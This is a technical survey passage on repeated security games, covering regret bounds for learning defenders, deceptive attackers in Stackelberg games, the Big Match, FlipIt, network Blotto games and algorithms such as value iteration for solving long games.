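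The calculation has to allow for the attackers' responses. If every attack last year hit the museum, guarding only the museum would be the best plan against that list of attacks, but the attackers would then have gone elsewhere. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, therefore compare the learner with the plan that would have done best against the same sequence of attackers, who could choose different targets in response.

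If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, a longer game doesn't help the learner, because she stays equally far behind in every round. If it grows more slowly, her average shortfall per round falls towards zero. The table shows this average for several rates of growth, leaving out constants:

| Growth of total regret | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
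| log T | 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 |
| √T | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| √T × log T | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| T^(2/3) | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| T/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### One attacker with fixed preferences

The defender learns fastest when she faces the same attacker every time and he always strikes the best target for the current round. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proves that one of her best plans also keeps his payoff as low as possible. If he strikes a target under some plan, this best plan must cover that target at least as heavily, since with less cover he could earn more there than he did under the first plan.

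Each attack rules out some of the coverage plans that could still be best. With two sites and one guard, the defender can halve the remaining range each round by trying its middle, so after ten rounds she knows the best coverage to within about 0.001. With n targets, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to n, compared with n³ for the best earlier method, and total regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as log T.

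Park and Dagher (2025), in *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, report equally quick learning in a simulated computer network. The defender places decoy machines and updates her beliefs about the attackers after each move she detects, and the attackers' success rate falls to zero within a few rounds. These attackers choose the best route for themselves and don't try to hide what they want.

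### A different attacker in every round

Balcan and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the attacker's type may change each round. The defender knows the k possible types and their payoffs, but not which one will come next, and the order may be the worst possible for her.

The defender has infinitely many possible plans but needs to compare only finitely many. In the first example, let g be the share of generalists among the attackers, and let p be her probability of guarding site 1. If p is above 1/2, generalists strike site 2 and specialists strike site 1, so her average loss is gp + (1−g)(1−p). This is linear in p, so the loss is lowest at one end of the range. She either guards the sites equally and loses 1/2, or guards site 1 almost always and loses about g, so she only has to find out which of these two plans is better. With more types and targets, the attackers' responses divide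 the possible plans into regions, and the best plan is always at, or very close to, a corner of one of them.

The defender can give each corner plan a weight and choose among them at random in proportion to the weights. After each round, she cuts each plan's weight according to how badly it would have done against the attacker who came. If she learns his type after every attack, her regret is at most of the order of

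$$\sqrt{T\,n^2k\,\log(nk)}.$$

Often the defender sees only which target the attacker struck. In that case, she doesn't know how he would have responded to her other plans, so she has to set some rounds aside for tests. Balcan and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the T rounds into equal blocks.
2. In each block, choose a few rounds at random and use them for test plans that help to tell the types apart. In the two-site example, one test with odds of 2/3 and 1/3 is enough.
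3. From the targets struck in those rounds, estimate how common each type was in the block, and from that how well every corner plan would have done.
4. Update the weights and use them to choose plans in the ordinary rounds of the next block.

If T rounds are divided into Z blocks, testing adds regret proportional to Z. The defender updates her weights only Z times, so the rest of her regret is about √Z blocks, or T/√Z rounds. More blocks let her learn faster but use more rounds for testing. The two sources of regret are equal when Z is T^(2/3), so total regret also grows as T^(2/3). For a game of 1,000 rounds, this gives about 100 blocks of ten rounds.

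In the test rounds, the defender only needs to check whether the attacker struck one particular target. Balcan and colleagues point out that this suits wildlife protection, where patrols and drones can search only a few areas at a time.

Later work has nearly removed the penalty for seeing less. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists results from 2023 and 2025 that replace T^(2/3) with √T times a logarithmic factor, each under somewhat different assumptions. Chen and colleagues remove the logarithmic factor too. In their model, the number of attackers, their types and the number of targets each one strikes can all change from round to round. The defender knows the possible payoffs but sees only the combined result of each round. She can use that one number and a small set of basic plans to estimate how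 every other plan would have done, so she doesn't need separate blocks for testing. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than √T in general.

If we ignore constants, the logarithmic factor keeps √T × log T larger than T^(2/3) until a game has about 24 million rounds.

The constants can also be large. With 10 targets and 5 types, Balcan and colleagues' first bound, which assumes that the defender learns each attacker's type, guarantees nothing before about 490 rounds, even if the omitted constant is only 1. The bound for a defender who sees only which target was attacked guarantees nothing before about 61,000 rounds. If she changed her patrols once a week, 490 rounds would take about nine years and 61,000 more than a thousand. Both bounds are for the worst case, so she may learn much faster, but they are little help in choosing a plan for a short game.

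The bounds also require a limited list of attacker types. Balcan and colleagues construct a game in which each attacker strikes a harmless target only if the defender's coverage lies within a certain range. Each new attacker's range is one half of the previous attacker's, picked by a coin toss. Earlier rounds don't help the defender guess which half, so she is wrong half the time. In hindsight, a single plan would have led every attacker to the harmless target, so her regret over T rounds is T/2, however large T is.

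### An attacker who misleads the learner

An attacker who expects to return may accept a lower payoff now to mislead the defender about what kind of attacker he is. Suppose the attacker in the first example is a generalist, and the defender runs her test. If he strikes site 1, his expected payoff is 1/3 instead of 2/3, but she takes him for a specialist and starts guarding site 1 almost all the time. He can then strike site 2 and succeed almost every time, instead of half the time.

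If that second strike makes her realise her mistake, he loses 1/3 by deceiving her and gains 1/2 one round later, so the deception is worthwhile if his discount factor is above 2/3. If she instead stops learning after the test and keeps the same plan until the end, he gains 1/2 in every later round. The deception is then worthwhile even if he is less patient, with a discount factor above 0.46 in a three-round game, 0.41 in a five-round game and 0.40 in a very long one. After the test, she loses almost 1 per round, twice as much as if she had guarded the sites equally and learned nothing.

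She can remove his reason to mislead her by reacting more slowly. Suppose she guards the sites equally for a while after the test, then adopts the plan the test suggests for the rest of a long game. She has to wait until his later gains, discounted to the round of the test, are worth less than the 1/3 he gives up:

| Attacker's discount factor | Rounds between the test and the new plan |
|---|---|
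| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 499 |

Haghtalab and colleagues develop this idea into a general method. If the attacker can earn at most 1 per round and his discount factor is γ, everything he can earn from D rounds ahead onwards is worth at most

$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

today. If the defender always ignores the latest rounds and her plan responds to an attack only D rounds later, he won't sacrifice more than this amount to mislead her. His choices are then close to the best ones for the current round, and she needs a learning method that can tolerate small errors. Their search does this by raising its estimate of the necessary coverage slightly less than each attack suggests.

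While she waits, the defender uses the best plan she has found so far, so the delay adds less and less regret. Her total regret is roughly n(log T + 1/(1−γ)), apart from smaller factors. The part due to the attacker's patience doesn't grow with the length of the game, so a long enough game still favours the learner. If she doesn't know his discount factor γ, she can run several searches at once with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on, though this increases her regret somewhat.

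This guarantee is weak in a short game against a patient attacker. With 10 targets and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the defender's loss includes a term on the order of 1,000 for the attacker's patience alone, so it is useless in a game of a few hundred rounds. If he doesn't discount at all, the method gives no guarantee.

### Expecting to be misled

The defender can also allow for deception when she interprets an attack. In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculate equilibria for two- and three-period games in which both sides choose simultaneously in each period. The defender knows the possible types of attacker and how likely each is. Nguyen and colleagues generated the payoffs at random and averaged results over 220 games. They count an attack as deceptive if the attacker strikes a target that isn't the best for the current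 period.

Deception is most common when the defender is unsure which type of attacker she faces, because one misleading attack does little to change a belief she is almost certain of. It is also more common when there are more targets, which give the attacker more ways to mislead her, and less common when she has enough guards to cover most targets.

In three-period games, the attacker is somewhat more likely to deceive in the first period than in two-period games. He also deceives when the defender already thinks his true type is fairly likely, since he can repeat the deception in the second period. This fits the earlier result that an attacker with a secret should reveal less of it when more periods remain. But the three-period calculations took more than 24 minutes with only five targets, so they don't show whether the trend continues in longer games.

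Nguyen and colleagues also compare defenders with different expectations. A deceptive attacker gains far more, and the defender loses far more, when she assumes he cares only about the current period than when she expects deception.

In one small case, there is provably an equilibrium in which the attacker doesn't deceive the defender and always attacks the best target for the current round. The defender has one guard and two targets. She commits to her odds of guarding each target before each attack, and doesn't randomise over which odds to commit to. The attacker is one of two types, and all rewards and penalties are nonzero. The result assumes that the defender reasons about the attacker's incentives, so it doesn't apply to a defender who treats every attack as a true sign of his type.

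### Learning how to spend a budget

A learner with a limited budget also has to decide how quickly to spend it. Leon and Etesami (2021), in *Online Learning in Budget-Constrained Dynamic Colonel Blotto Games*, study a learner who plays Colonel Blotto for T rounds with a single stock of troops. In each round, she decides how many troops to use and how to divide them among n battlefields. She sees her total winnings but not which battlefields she won. Her opponent draws his allocation from the same unknown distribution in every round.

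With ten battlefields and up to 20 troops per round, she has about 30 million possible allocations, too many to try one by one. The algorithm treats each allocation as a path through a network, where each link represents sending a certain number of troops to a certain battlefield. The network has only 2,121 links, and many allocations share links, so the result of one round gives some information about all the allocations that share them.

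A second learning rule controls how quickly the learner uses up her troops. When she uses more than her average budget per round, it tends to subtract a penalty for the troops she used from the winnings that the first rule learns from. When she uses fewer, it tends to leave the winnings unchanged.

Leon and Etesami prove that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(1/6) × √B, where B is the total budget, ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on T or B. Longer campaigns usually have larger budgets, so the bound usually grows faster than T^(1/6). If the learner has a fixed average number of troops per round, B grows in proportion to T, and the bound grows as T^(2/3).

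In one of the paper's simulations, the opponent sends two troops to every battlefield except one, and the learner has an average of one troop per round. Her best plan is to send one troop to the open battlefield every round, but she first has to find that battlefield. If she knew that exactly one was open, she could try them one at a time. With ten battlefields, that would take at most ten rounds, which is a tenth of a 100-round game but only a hundredth of a 1,000-round game. In all the paper's simulations, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

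The opponent's allocations never respond to what the learner does. An opponent who looked ahead could leave a battlefield open for a few rounds to attract the learner's troops, as the generalist misled the defender with two sites. Leon and Etesami leave the study of a strategic opponent to future work.

### Learning from people

Real attackers make mistakes and forget. Blum and colleagues describe models in which an attacker doesn't always choose the best target, but is more likely to choose one the more attractive it seems to him. That attractiveness depends on how he weighs the chance of getting caught, the reward and the penalty. Researchers can estimate these weights from past attacks.

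In another model they describe, train passengers decide whether to buy a ticket based on the patrols of the last few days. If a passenger remembers three days, patrolling every third day always leads him to estimate a one-in-three chance of meeting a patrol. The best patrol pattern then depends more on how far back passengers remember than on how many days the game lasts.

*Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises models of this kind for learning from past attacks without accounting for how the attacker changes his behaviour depending on whether those attacks succeeded. The paper also rejects the assumption that the first few rounds will provide enough data for a reliable model. A defender who fits such a model early and then stops updating it could therefore be wrong for most of a long game, even if nobody is trying to mislead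 her.

Experiments with recruited players are good for studying this kind of adaptation because the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every choice, including the failures. A ranger, by contrast, finds only some of the snares in a forest and rarely knows who set them. But laboratory players usually play for small sums over a short time, so their choices reveal more about reactions to a recent success or failure than about deception over several years. The students in the siege experiment rarely gave up when backward induction showed that they should, which suggests that people may also plan deception less carefully than the attackers in these models do.

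## Games with no fixed last period

The final phase of the air campaigns and the last-minute use of a software exploit both depend on the players knowing which period is the last. Real conflicts rarely have a known last period, so it matters which end effects remain when the end is far away, random or nonexistent.

### An end that could come at any time

Suppose the game continues after each period with probability β and otherwise stops. A payoff two periods from now arrives with probability β², so a player who doesn't discount values it as a player with discount factor β would in a game that never ends. The expected number of periods, counting the current one, is 1/(1−β), or ten when β is 0.9. With that β, a player who reaches the tenth period still expects ten periods, including that one, whereas a player in a fixed ten-period game knows the tenth is the last.

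The barrier from the first section costs 10 and saves the defender 4 a period. In a fixed ten-period game, it is not worth buying in the last two periods, when it would save at most 8. If the game instead continues after each period with probability 0.9, the barrier saves an expected 40 whenever she buys it, so it is worth buying in any period.

The same reasoning applies to Shapley's stochastic games, the model behind the recursion in the first section. Renault shows that if such a game is endless and discounted, each side has an optimal plan that depends on the state but not on the date. The recursion then loses its count of periods:

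$$V(s) = \text{val}\Big[\, u(s,a,d) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,d)\, V(s') \Big].$$

V appears on both sides of the equation because the future from a given state looks the same on every date. Only one V satisfies the equation. Changing V by at most x on the right changes the result by at most βx, so if the largest gap between two solutions were x, it would also have to be at most βx. Since β < 1, that is possible only if x is zero.

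### Long games and patient players

One of Renault's examples can be read as a game between an intruder who needs to break into a computer system once and a defender who can scan it only once. If he breaks in while she isn't scanning, he earns 1 in that period and every later one. If she scans in the same period, he earns nothing for the rest of the game. If she scans while he waits, she has used her only scan, and he earns 1 per period from then on. If neither acts, he earns 0 for that period and they face the same choice in the next.

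When both know the length, he breaks in with probability 0.25 if ten periods are left, 0.38 if three are left and 0.5 in the last. If the game continues with probability 0.9, he breaks in with probability 0.24 in every period. His average payoff, weighted by the chance of reaching each period, is 1/(1+√(1−β)). The table compares it with his average in games of known length:

| Expected number of periods | Known length | Random end |
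|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 100 | 0.907 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

Both columns approach 1, because a single scan can't protect a system for thousands of periods. Bewley and Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the two averages always approach the same number in zero-sum stochastic games with finitely many states and actions, where both sides see the state and each other's moves. But Renault also describes a game with infinitely many actions in which the averages never converge.

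Mertens and Neyman proved a stronger result in 1982. In the same class of games, each side has a single plan that does almost as well as the limit in every sufficiently long game, so neither side needs to know the length. At each step, the player makes the best move for an imaginary discount factor, which it adjusts to be more patient after good payoffs and less patient after poor ones. When each side has a secret, as in the section on hidden information, such a plan may not exist.

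These results are about averages, which can hide an end effect. In another of Renault's examples, a single player earns 1 every second period by moving back and forth between two positions. If he knows when the game ends, he can earn 1 more in total by leaving this cycle three or four periods before the end. This gain is the same however long the game is, so no single plan is exactly optimal for every long game. But a player who ignores the end loses only 1, which hardly affects the average of a long game.

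### One strike that can't be undone

The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, shows how difficult it can be to plan without an end. In an attack-and-defence version, the defender decides each day whether to open or close a site, and the attacker decides whether to use his only strike. The payoffs to him are:

| | Site open | Site closed |
|---|---|---|
| He strikes | 1 today and every later day | 0 today and every later day |
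| He waits | 0 today, and the game goes on | 1 today, and the game goes on |

Closing the site stops a strike for good but costs the defender 1 if no strike comes.

Suppose n days are left and the last n−1 are worth (n−1)/2 to the attacker. If he strikes today with probability p, he expects pn + (1−p)(n−1)/2 when the site is open and (1−p)(n+1)/2 when it is closed. The two are equal when p = 1/(n+1), which gives him n/2. The defender holds him to n/2 by closing the site half the time. The average payoff is therefore 1/2 per day, however long the game is.

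In a ten-day game, the attacker strikes on the first day with probability 1/11. If he hasn't struck before the last day, he strikes then with probability 1/2. If the game instead has no fixed last day and continues after each day with probability 0.9, he strikes with probability 1/11 every day.

Suppose the game never ends and only the long-run average payoff counts. As the number of periods n grows, the probability of striking, 1/(n+1), falls to zero, but an attacker who never strikes gains nothing against a defender who always leaves the site open. If he strikes with the same small probability every day, she can keep the site closed until he strikes and fails.

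Varying his probability of striking by date doesn't help him either. If his daily probabilities add up to infinity, he is certain to strike eventually, and she keeps the site closed. If they add up to a finite number, she closes the site until he has almost no chance of striking later, then leaves it open forever. Any plan that depends only on the date therefore guarantees him nothing.

Blackwell and Ferguson found in 1968 that he can do almost as well as 1/2 by reacting to her past choices. Let m be the number of days she has closed the site minus the number she has left it open. He picks a whole number M and strikes with probability

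$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

The attacker becomes less likely to strike when the defender often closes the site, because he is already earning well. When she often leaves it open, he earns little and a strike has a better chance of succeeding, so he becomes more likely to strike. With M = 9, he strikes on the first day with probability 1/100, and he is certain to strike once she has left the site open nine more times than she has closed it.

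Renault proves that over T days this plan earns him an average of at least M/(2(M+1)) − M/(2T). With M = 9, the guarantee is 0.405 over 100 days and 0.4455 over 1,000. With M = 99, it is zero over 100 days but 0.49 over 10,000. A larger M brings the guarantee closer to 1/2 in long games but lowers it in shorter ones.

The attacker can't guarantee exactly 1/2 in the endless game. If the defender always leaves the site open, he gets nothing unless he strikes at some point. She can leave it open until the first day on which he might strike, close it that day, and toss a coin every day after that to decide whether to close it. He then gets 0 if he strikes that day and 1/2 on average if he doesn't, so his expectation is below 1/2.

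The attacker has to remember something about the past, but perhaps not much. *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* shows that a plan using both the date and a finite memory can work, although neither helps alone. For stochastic games in general, *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) finds nearly optimal plans in which the number of memory states grows only logarithmically with the number of periods, even if the opponent can see the memory. The attacker's problem is also much easier if the defender has to close the site with the same probability every day. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that a patient attacker can then secure the full 1/2, because he can learn that probability by watching.

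### Threats without a last period

When the game isn't zero-sum, removing the last period can change the outcome completely. Suppose two neighbouring states decide in every period whether to raid each other, and each raid adds 3 to the raider's payoff and takes 4 from the victim's. In a single period, each state does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and get −1, although both would get 0 if neither raided. If they know the game lasts a hundred periods, backward induction leads them to raid in every one.

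If the end is random, each state can threaten to raid forever after any raid. The threat is credible because once one side raids, the other does best to raid too. A state that breaks the peace gains 3 today and loses 1 in every later period, an expected loss of β/(1−β), where β is the chance that the game continues for another period. The threat therefore deters raids if β is at least 3/4. This means peace can hold in a game that lasts four periods on average, but not in one that lasts exactly a hundred. A milder threat of five periods of raids, followed by a return to peace, works if β is at least about 0.83.

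Raiding in every period remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it. The same reasoning applies to the firm in the market game, which gave way to every rival when the last round was known. Suppose all later rivals will enter if it ever gives way. Fighting costs it 2 today and saves it 1 in each later round, so it is willing to fight if β is at least 2/3. The chain-store paradox therefore requires both a known last round and certainty about the firm's payoffs.

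Such arrangements cannot work in zero-sum games, with or without a last period, because each side can guarantee itself the value of the remaining game whatever the other threatens or demands. In the Big Match, the attacker reacts to past play only to secure the value.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, study what a defender gains by reacting to the past when the game isn't zero-sum. In each period, she protects one of several targets and the attacker strikes one. She picks her target at random, with odds that depend only on which target she protected and which he struck in the previous period. With suitable odds, she can force the two sides' long-run average payoffs to satisfy a linear equation, whatever he does. A defender who tosses a coin to choose between two equal doors does a simple version of this, since she fixes the attacker's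 success rate at one half.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a plan of this kind never gives the defender more than the best strategy she could commit to in the repeated game. Its main advantage is that she can calculate it much faster. Their condition for matching the best commitment exactly is strict. For all but two targets, the pairs of payoffs from an unprotected attack must lie on one straight line, which becomes less likely as the number of targets grows. When the condition fails, the plan may give her a worse result than the best commitment.

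### FlipIt

FlipIt is a game about a single resource, such as a server, that either side can seize at any time. Researchers at the security company RSA invented it to model attacks that can go undetected for months. Each side pays a fixed cost per move, and whoever moved last controls the resource and earns 1 a day from it. Neither side sees the other's moves or knows who is in control.

The simplest plan is to move at regular intervals from a random starting point. If the defender moves every 10 days and the attacker every 20, each attacker move falls at a random point between two defender moves. The attacker then keeps control for an average of 5 days out of every 20, or a quarter of the time. In general, if the slower side makes $\alpha_s$ moves a day and the faster side makes $\alpha_f$, the slower side is in control for a share $\alpha_s/(2\alpha_f)$ of the time.

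Suppose a move costs the defender 1 and the attacker 2, and holding the resource earns 1 a day. In the equilibrium with regular intervals, the defender moves every four days and the attacker every eight. The attacker controls the resource a quarter of the time but spends everything he earns on moves. The defender earns 0.75 a day and spends 0.25, for a net 0.5. If she could publicly commit to moving slightly more often than every four days, he would stay away and she would net almost 0.75. But her moves are secret, and she would have no reason to move if he stayed away, so he can't rely on her to keep this up.

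Moving at regular intervals is efficient, because a player who moves again soon after her last move rarely changes anything. Against an attacker who moves at random times, every 20 days on average, a defender who also moves at random, every 10 days on average, is in control 67% of the time. If she moves exactly every 10 days, she is in control 79% of the time. But a regular schedule is risky if the attacker learns when she last moved, because he can then move just after she does.

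*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (Zhang, Zheng and Shroff, 2015) models a game in which the attacker sees the defender's moves, attacks take a random time to succeed, and each side is limited in how often it can act across many machines. Defending at regular intervals remains a best reply if the attacker draws his waiting time after each recovery independently from the same distribution. That attack strategy is also a best reply to regular defence.

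### FlipIt with discounting

The original game gives a day ten years from now the same weight as today. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues, in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing*, let later gains and costs count for less. The defender starts in control, and this head start now has some value, whereas a few days mean nothing in an average over an endless game. If both sides move at random times, the attacker's share of the discounted total is

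$$\frac{\eta_A}{\eta_A+\eta_D+\rho},$$

where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_D$ are the average numbers of moves per day and ρ is the discount rate. If each side moves once a day on average and the weight of the future halves each day, his share is 0.37 instead of 0.5.

Discounting also limits what a move can be worth. Permanent control has a present value of 1/ρ, or 10 when ρ is 0.1, so a player whose moves cost more than that never moves. Without discounting, a single move against an opponent who never responds would be worth making whatever it cost.

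The defender may also not resist a slow attacker. With random timing, ρ = 0.1 and a cost of 1 per move, the formula implies that she moves only if the attacker moves, on average, between once every 79 days and once every 1.3 days. A faster attacker would retake the resource too soon, and the loss from a slower one is too distant to justify the cost of moving now. Without discounting, she would resist any attacker who moves less than once a day, however rarely he moves.

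Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues argue in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* that regular intervals don't suit a resource that loses value. They propose that a player move each time a fixed share of the resource's total value has passed. If that share is a fifth and ρ is 0.1, she might move on days 1, 4, 7, 12 and 23 and then never again. She therefore has a last move even though the game has no end.

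This schedule makes sense for stolen plans or passwords that go out of date while the cost of a move stays the same. It makes less sense if the discount rate is the chance that the game stops. Discounting then shrinks costs as much as gains, and a player who reaches day 23 faces much the same future as on day 1, so she has little reason to slow down.

### Holding a network

In some contests, the defender needs a larger force the longer the game lasts, but only up to a point. In *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation*, Guan, Shishika and colleagues (2023) study a Blotto game on a network of sites. In each period, the defender moves her forces by at most one link, and the attacker sees where they are before moving his by at most one link. She loses as soon as he outnumbers her at any site she has to protect. Guan and colleagues calculate the ratio of her force to his that she needs to hold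 out for T periods.

On a one-way ring of sites where the attacker can stay or move forward, a defender with twice his force can hold for any number of periods. She matches his force at its current site and at the next one, and moves her forces forward as he advances. On other networks, forces that cover his next move may be too far away to cover the one after. In a three-site example with his whole force at one particular site, she needs a force equal to his to survive his next move, twice his force to hold for two periods and three times his force to hold for ever. On a six-site network, she needs 3.5 times his force to hold for two periods and 4 times to hold for ever.

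The required ratio never falls as T grows, because a force that can hold for ten periods can also hold for nine. It has an upper limit if forces can travel from every site to every other, because the defender can then send enough units round the shortest loop through each site to keep a force equal to the attacker's there at all times. On all the two-way networks that Guan and colleagues tried, the ratio stopped changing once T reached the number of sites.

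The links between sites can matter much more than the number of periods. On a five-site ring where forces can move in only one direction, the defender can defend indefinitely with a force equal to the attacker's. If one link becomes two-way, she needs five times his force. If a second link also becomes two-way, she needs four times his force.

### Counterterrorism without an end

Faria and Arce (2021), in *The Path of Terror Attacks*, model a government and a terrorist group that both build up capacity over an infinite number of periods. The government moves first in each period. The group's capacity declines unless the group invests in it, and changing capacity quickly means giving up attacks. The government's costs rise with the group's capacity, because it has to find hidden terrorists before it can target them.

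Faria and Arce conclude that only a government more impatient than the terrorists would try to eliminate them completely. Terrorist groups are usually short-lived and probably impatient, so most governments would treat terrorism as a permanent problem. This conclusion is fragile because the proof assumes a steady state that exists only if the two sides' discount rates and the rate at which the group's capacity wears out satisfy an exact equation. If the terrorists discount the future at 5% a period and lose 10% of their capacity each period, the government has to discount at exactly 16.7%.

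They also conclude that attacks rise and fall in cycles that government policy can't influence, so a lull may not mean that the policy is working. But the cycles don't follow from their own condition for the group's best investment. If policy is constant, that condition makes any departure from a steady rate of investment grow in every later period. The group therefore invests at a constant rate, and its capacity moves smoothly towards its long-run level.

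Preparation can still cause a lull in attacks, but only once, at the start of the game. In the earlier example, the attacker can build up his chance of success before he strikes. He builds for four periods if the game has a fixed length of ten. If the game instead continues with probability 0.9 after each period, he builds for seven, because he always expects ten more periods in which to use what he has built.

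## Computing equilibria when the game is long

Backward induction solves one small game for every state in every period, so solving a long game takes little computation if the number of states stays small. The number of states depends partly on what the players can see.

In each period of Zhuang and colleagues' signalling game, the attacker has eight possible plans, because he can strike or hold back after each of three announcements. Each of the two defender types has six, because she picks one of two defences and one of three announcements, so there are 8 × 6 × 6 = 288 combinations to compare. If the attacker sees past defences, only the latest defence and his belief about her type matter. Zhuang and colleagues allow the belief 101 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so each period after the first has 2 × 101 = 202 states. An extra period therefore adds only 202 one-period games to solve.

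If he never sees her past defences, the analyst can't solve the periods one at a time. The attacker's chances today depend on what she built yesterday, which he can only infer from her whole plan. The analyst therefore has to compare complete plans for the whole game, and N periods give 288^N combinations:

| Periods | Combinations if he sees past defences | Combinations if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
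| 2 | 57,504 | 82,944 |
| 3 | 114,720 | 24 million |
| 5 | 229,152 | 2 trillion |
| 10 | 515,232 | 4 × 10²⁴ |

Other games have too many states in each period. In the attrition game of Iqbal and colleagues, the state is the set of surviving assets, so a game with N assets and H periods has up to H(2^N − 1) combinations of state and period. With 20 assets and ten periods, that is about 10.5 million. Doubling the periods doubles this number, while adding ten assets multiplies it by about a thousand.

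Short attrition games take less computation than the formula suggests, because the attacker destroys at most one asset per period. A three-period game that starts with 20 assets can reach only 233 combinations of period and surviving assets, and a ten-period game about 924,000. Each added period requires more work than the last until every set of survivors is reachable. After that, each one adds the same amount.

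The number of attacks can matter as much as the number of periods. De Nittis and Gatti (2018), in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets*, study a patroller who moves between sites while an attacker with several teams can strike one site to draw her away from another. The time needed to find the equilibrium path grows moderately with the size of the map if the number of teams is fixed, but exponentially with the number of teams. If the number of teams is not fixed, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Assuming fewer teams to simplify the calculation is risky, because De Nittis and Gatti show that a defender who misjudges the number by one can do arbitrarily badly, as a ratio, compared with one who guesses correctly.

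### Linear programs when the defender moves first

If the defender moves first in each period, the analyst can solve each state with one linear program per target. The inputs are the defender's number of guards and the payoffs at each target, including continuation values. For each target, the analyst assumes that the attacker strikes it and finds the defender's best coverage, subject to the condition that no other target gives the attacker a higher payoff. The defender then uses whichever of these coverages gives her the highest payoff.

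In the three-asset attrition game with two periods and no discounting, this takes three programs for the first period. The defender's expected payoff over the two periods is −2.30 if she steers the attacker to asset 1, 0.21 for asset 2, and 3.41 for asset 3. Steering him to asset 3 is the plan described earlier.

This method gives the exact solution for each state, provided the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Iqbal and colleagues also give a shortcut for states in which the defender can make all the surviving targets equally attractive, though the analyst still has to check the result against the alternatives. The method's weakness is the number of states, since a ten-period game with 20 assets could need about 12 million programs.

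### Repeating the recursion until it settles

Value iteration is one method for solving games without a fixed end. The analyst guesses a value for every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of Shapley's equation and solves the one-period game at each state. The values of those games become the next guesses. In a zero-sum game with discount factor β, each round multiplies the largest error by at most β. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 rounds if β is 0.9, 459 if it is 0.99 and 4,603 if it is 0.999.

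If value iteration starts from a guess of zero everywhere, its values after k rounds are exactly those of a game that stops after k periods. As k grows, the extra periods eventually stop mattering. For the intruder who needs to break in once against a defender with one scan, in a game that continues with probability 0.9, the average payoff is 0.500 after one round, 0.645 after two, 0.746 after five and 0.759 after ten, compared with a true value of 0.760. This convergence is much faster than guaranteed, since the guarantee after ten rounds is only that the error is at most 35% of its original size.

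Policy iteration starts with a plan for the defender instead of a guess at what each state is worth. The analyst finds the attacker's best reply in the endless game and calculates each state's value if both sides keep to these plans forever. The analyst then solves the one-period games again with these values to get a new plan for the defender. The method usually takes fewer rounds, but each round is more work.

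Iqbal and colleagues list both methods among the common tools for dynamic security models. In discounted zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, both converge to the right answer. If the game isn't zero-sum, they may not, because a small change in the values can switch which equilibrium the analyst selects in a one-period game. Both methods need a value for every state, so neither avoids the problem of having too many states.

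### When one side sees less

If the defender can't see the state, the computation uses her belief about it instead, and that belief can be any probability. The simplest remedy is to round the belief, as Zhuang and colleagues do. Because they always round down, small errors can build up in a long game.

Suppose the two defender types' patrols are worth 2 and 2.1, and the attacker thinks the defender is the first type with probability 0.9. A successful attack should raise this probability to 0.903, which the rule rounds down to 0.90. A failed attack should lower it to 0.899, which the rule rounds down to 0.89. After three successes and seven failures, the correct belief is still almost 0.90, but the rounded belief has fallen to 0.83. Rounding in smaller steps reduces the error but adds states, and this kind of rounding gives no guarantee for the final plan.

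A more reliable approach uses upper and lower bounds to solve zero-sum games in which only one side lacks information. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explain that the general problem, in which both sides may lack information, is computationally intractable, and that each side must also form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. If the attacker sees everything except the defender's current move, the defender can plan using only its own belief. This assumption is pessimistic, but a plan that works against such an attacker also works against one who knows less.

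The value of such a game to the defender is a convex function of her belief, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) used this convexity in the first algorithm for games in which a pursuer can't see the evader. With it, a calculation at one belief helps bound the value at others. A line that touches the graph from below is a lower bound everywhere, and straight lines between known points are an upper bound.

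Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2017), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, turn this into a search that concentrates on the beliefs that matter most:

1. Start with a lower and an upper bound on the value at every belief.
2. At the defender's initial belief, solve the current period with linear programs, once with each bound standing in for the future.
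3. Among the beliefs that could come next, go to the one where the gap between the bounds most exceeds what is allowed, and repeat the calculation there.
4. Tighten the bounds at every belief visited along the way.
5. Stop when the gap at the initial belief is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

They prove that the search converges to optimal play, and tested it on pursuit, patrolling and search games.

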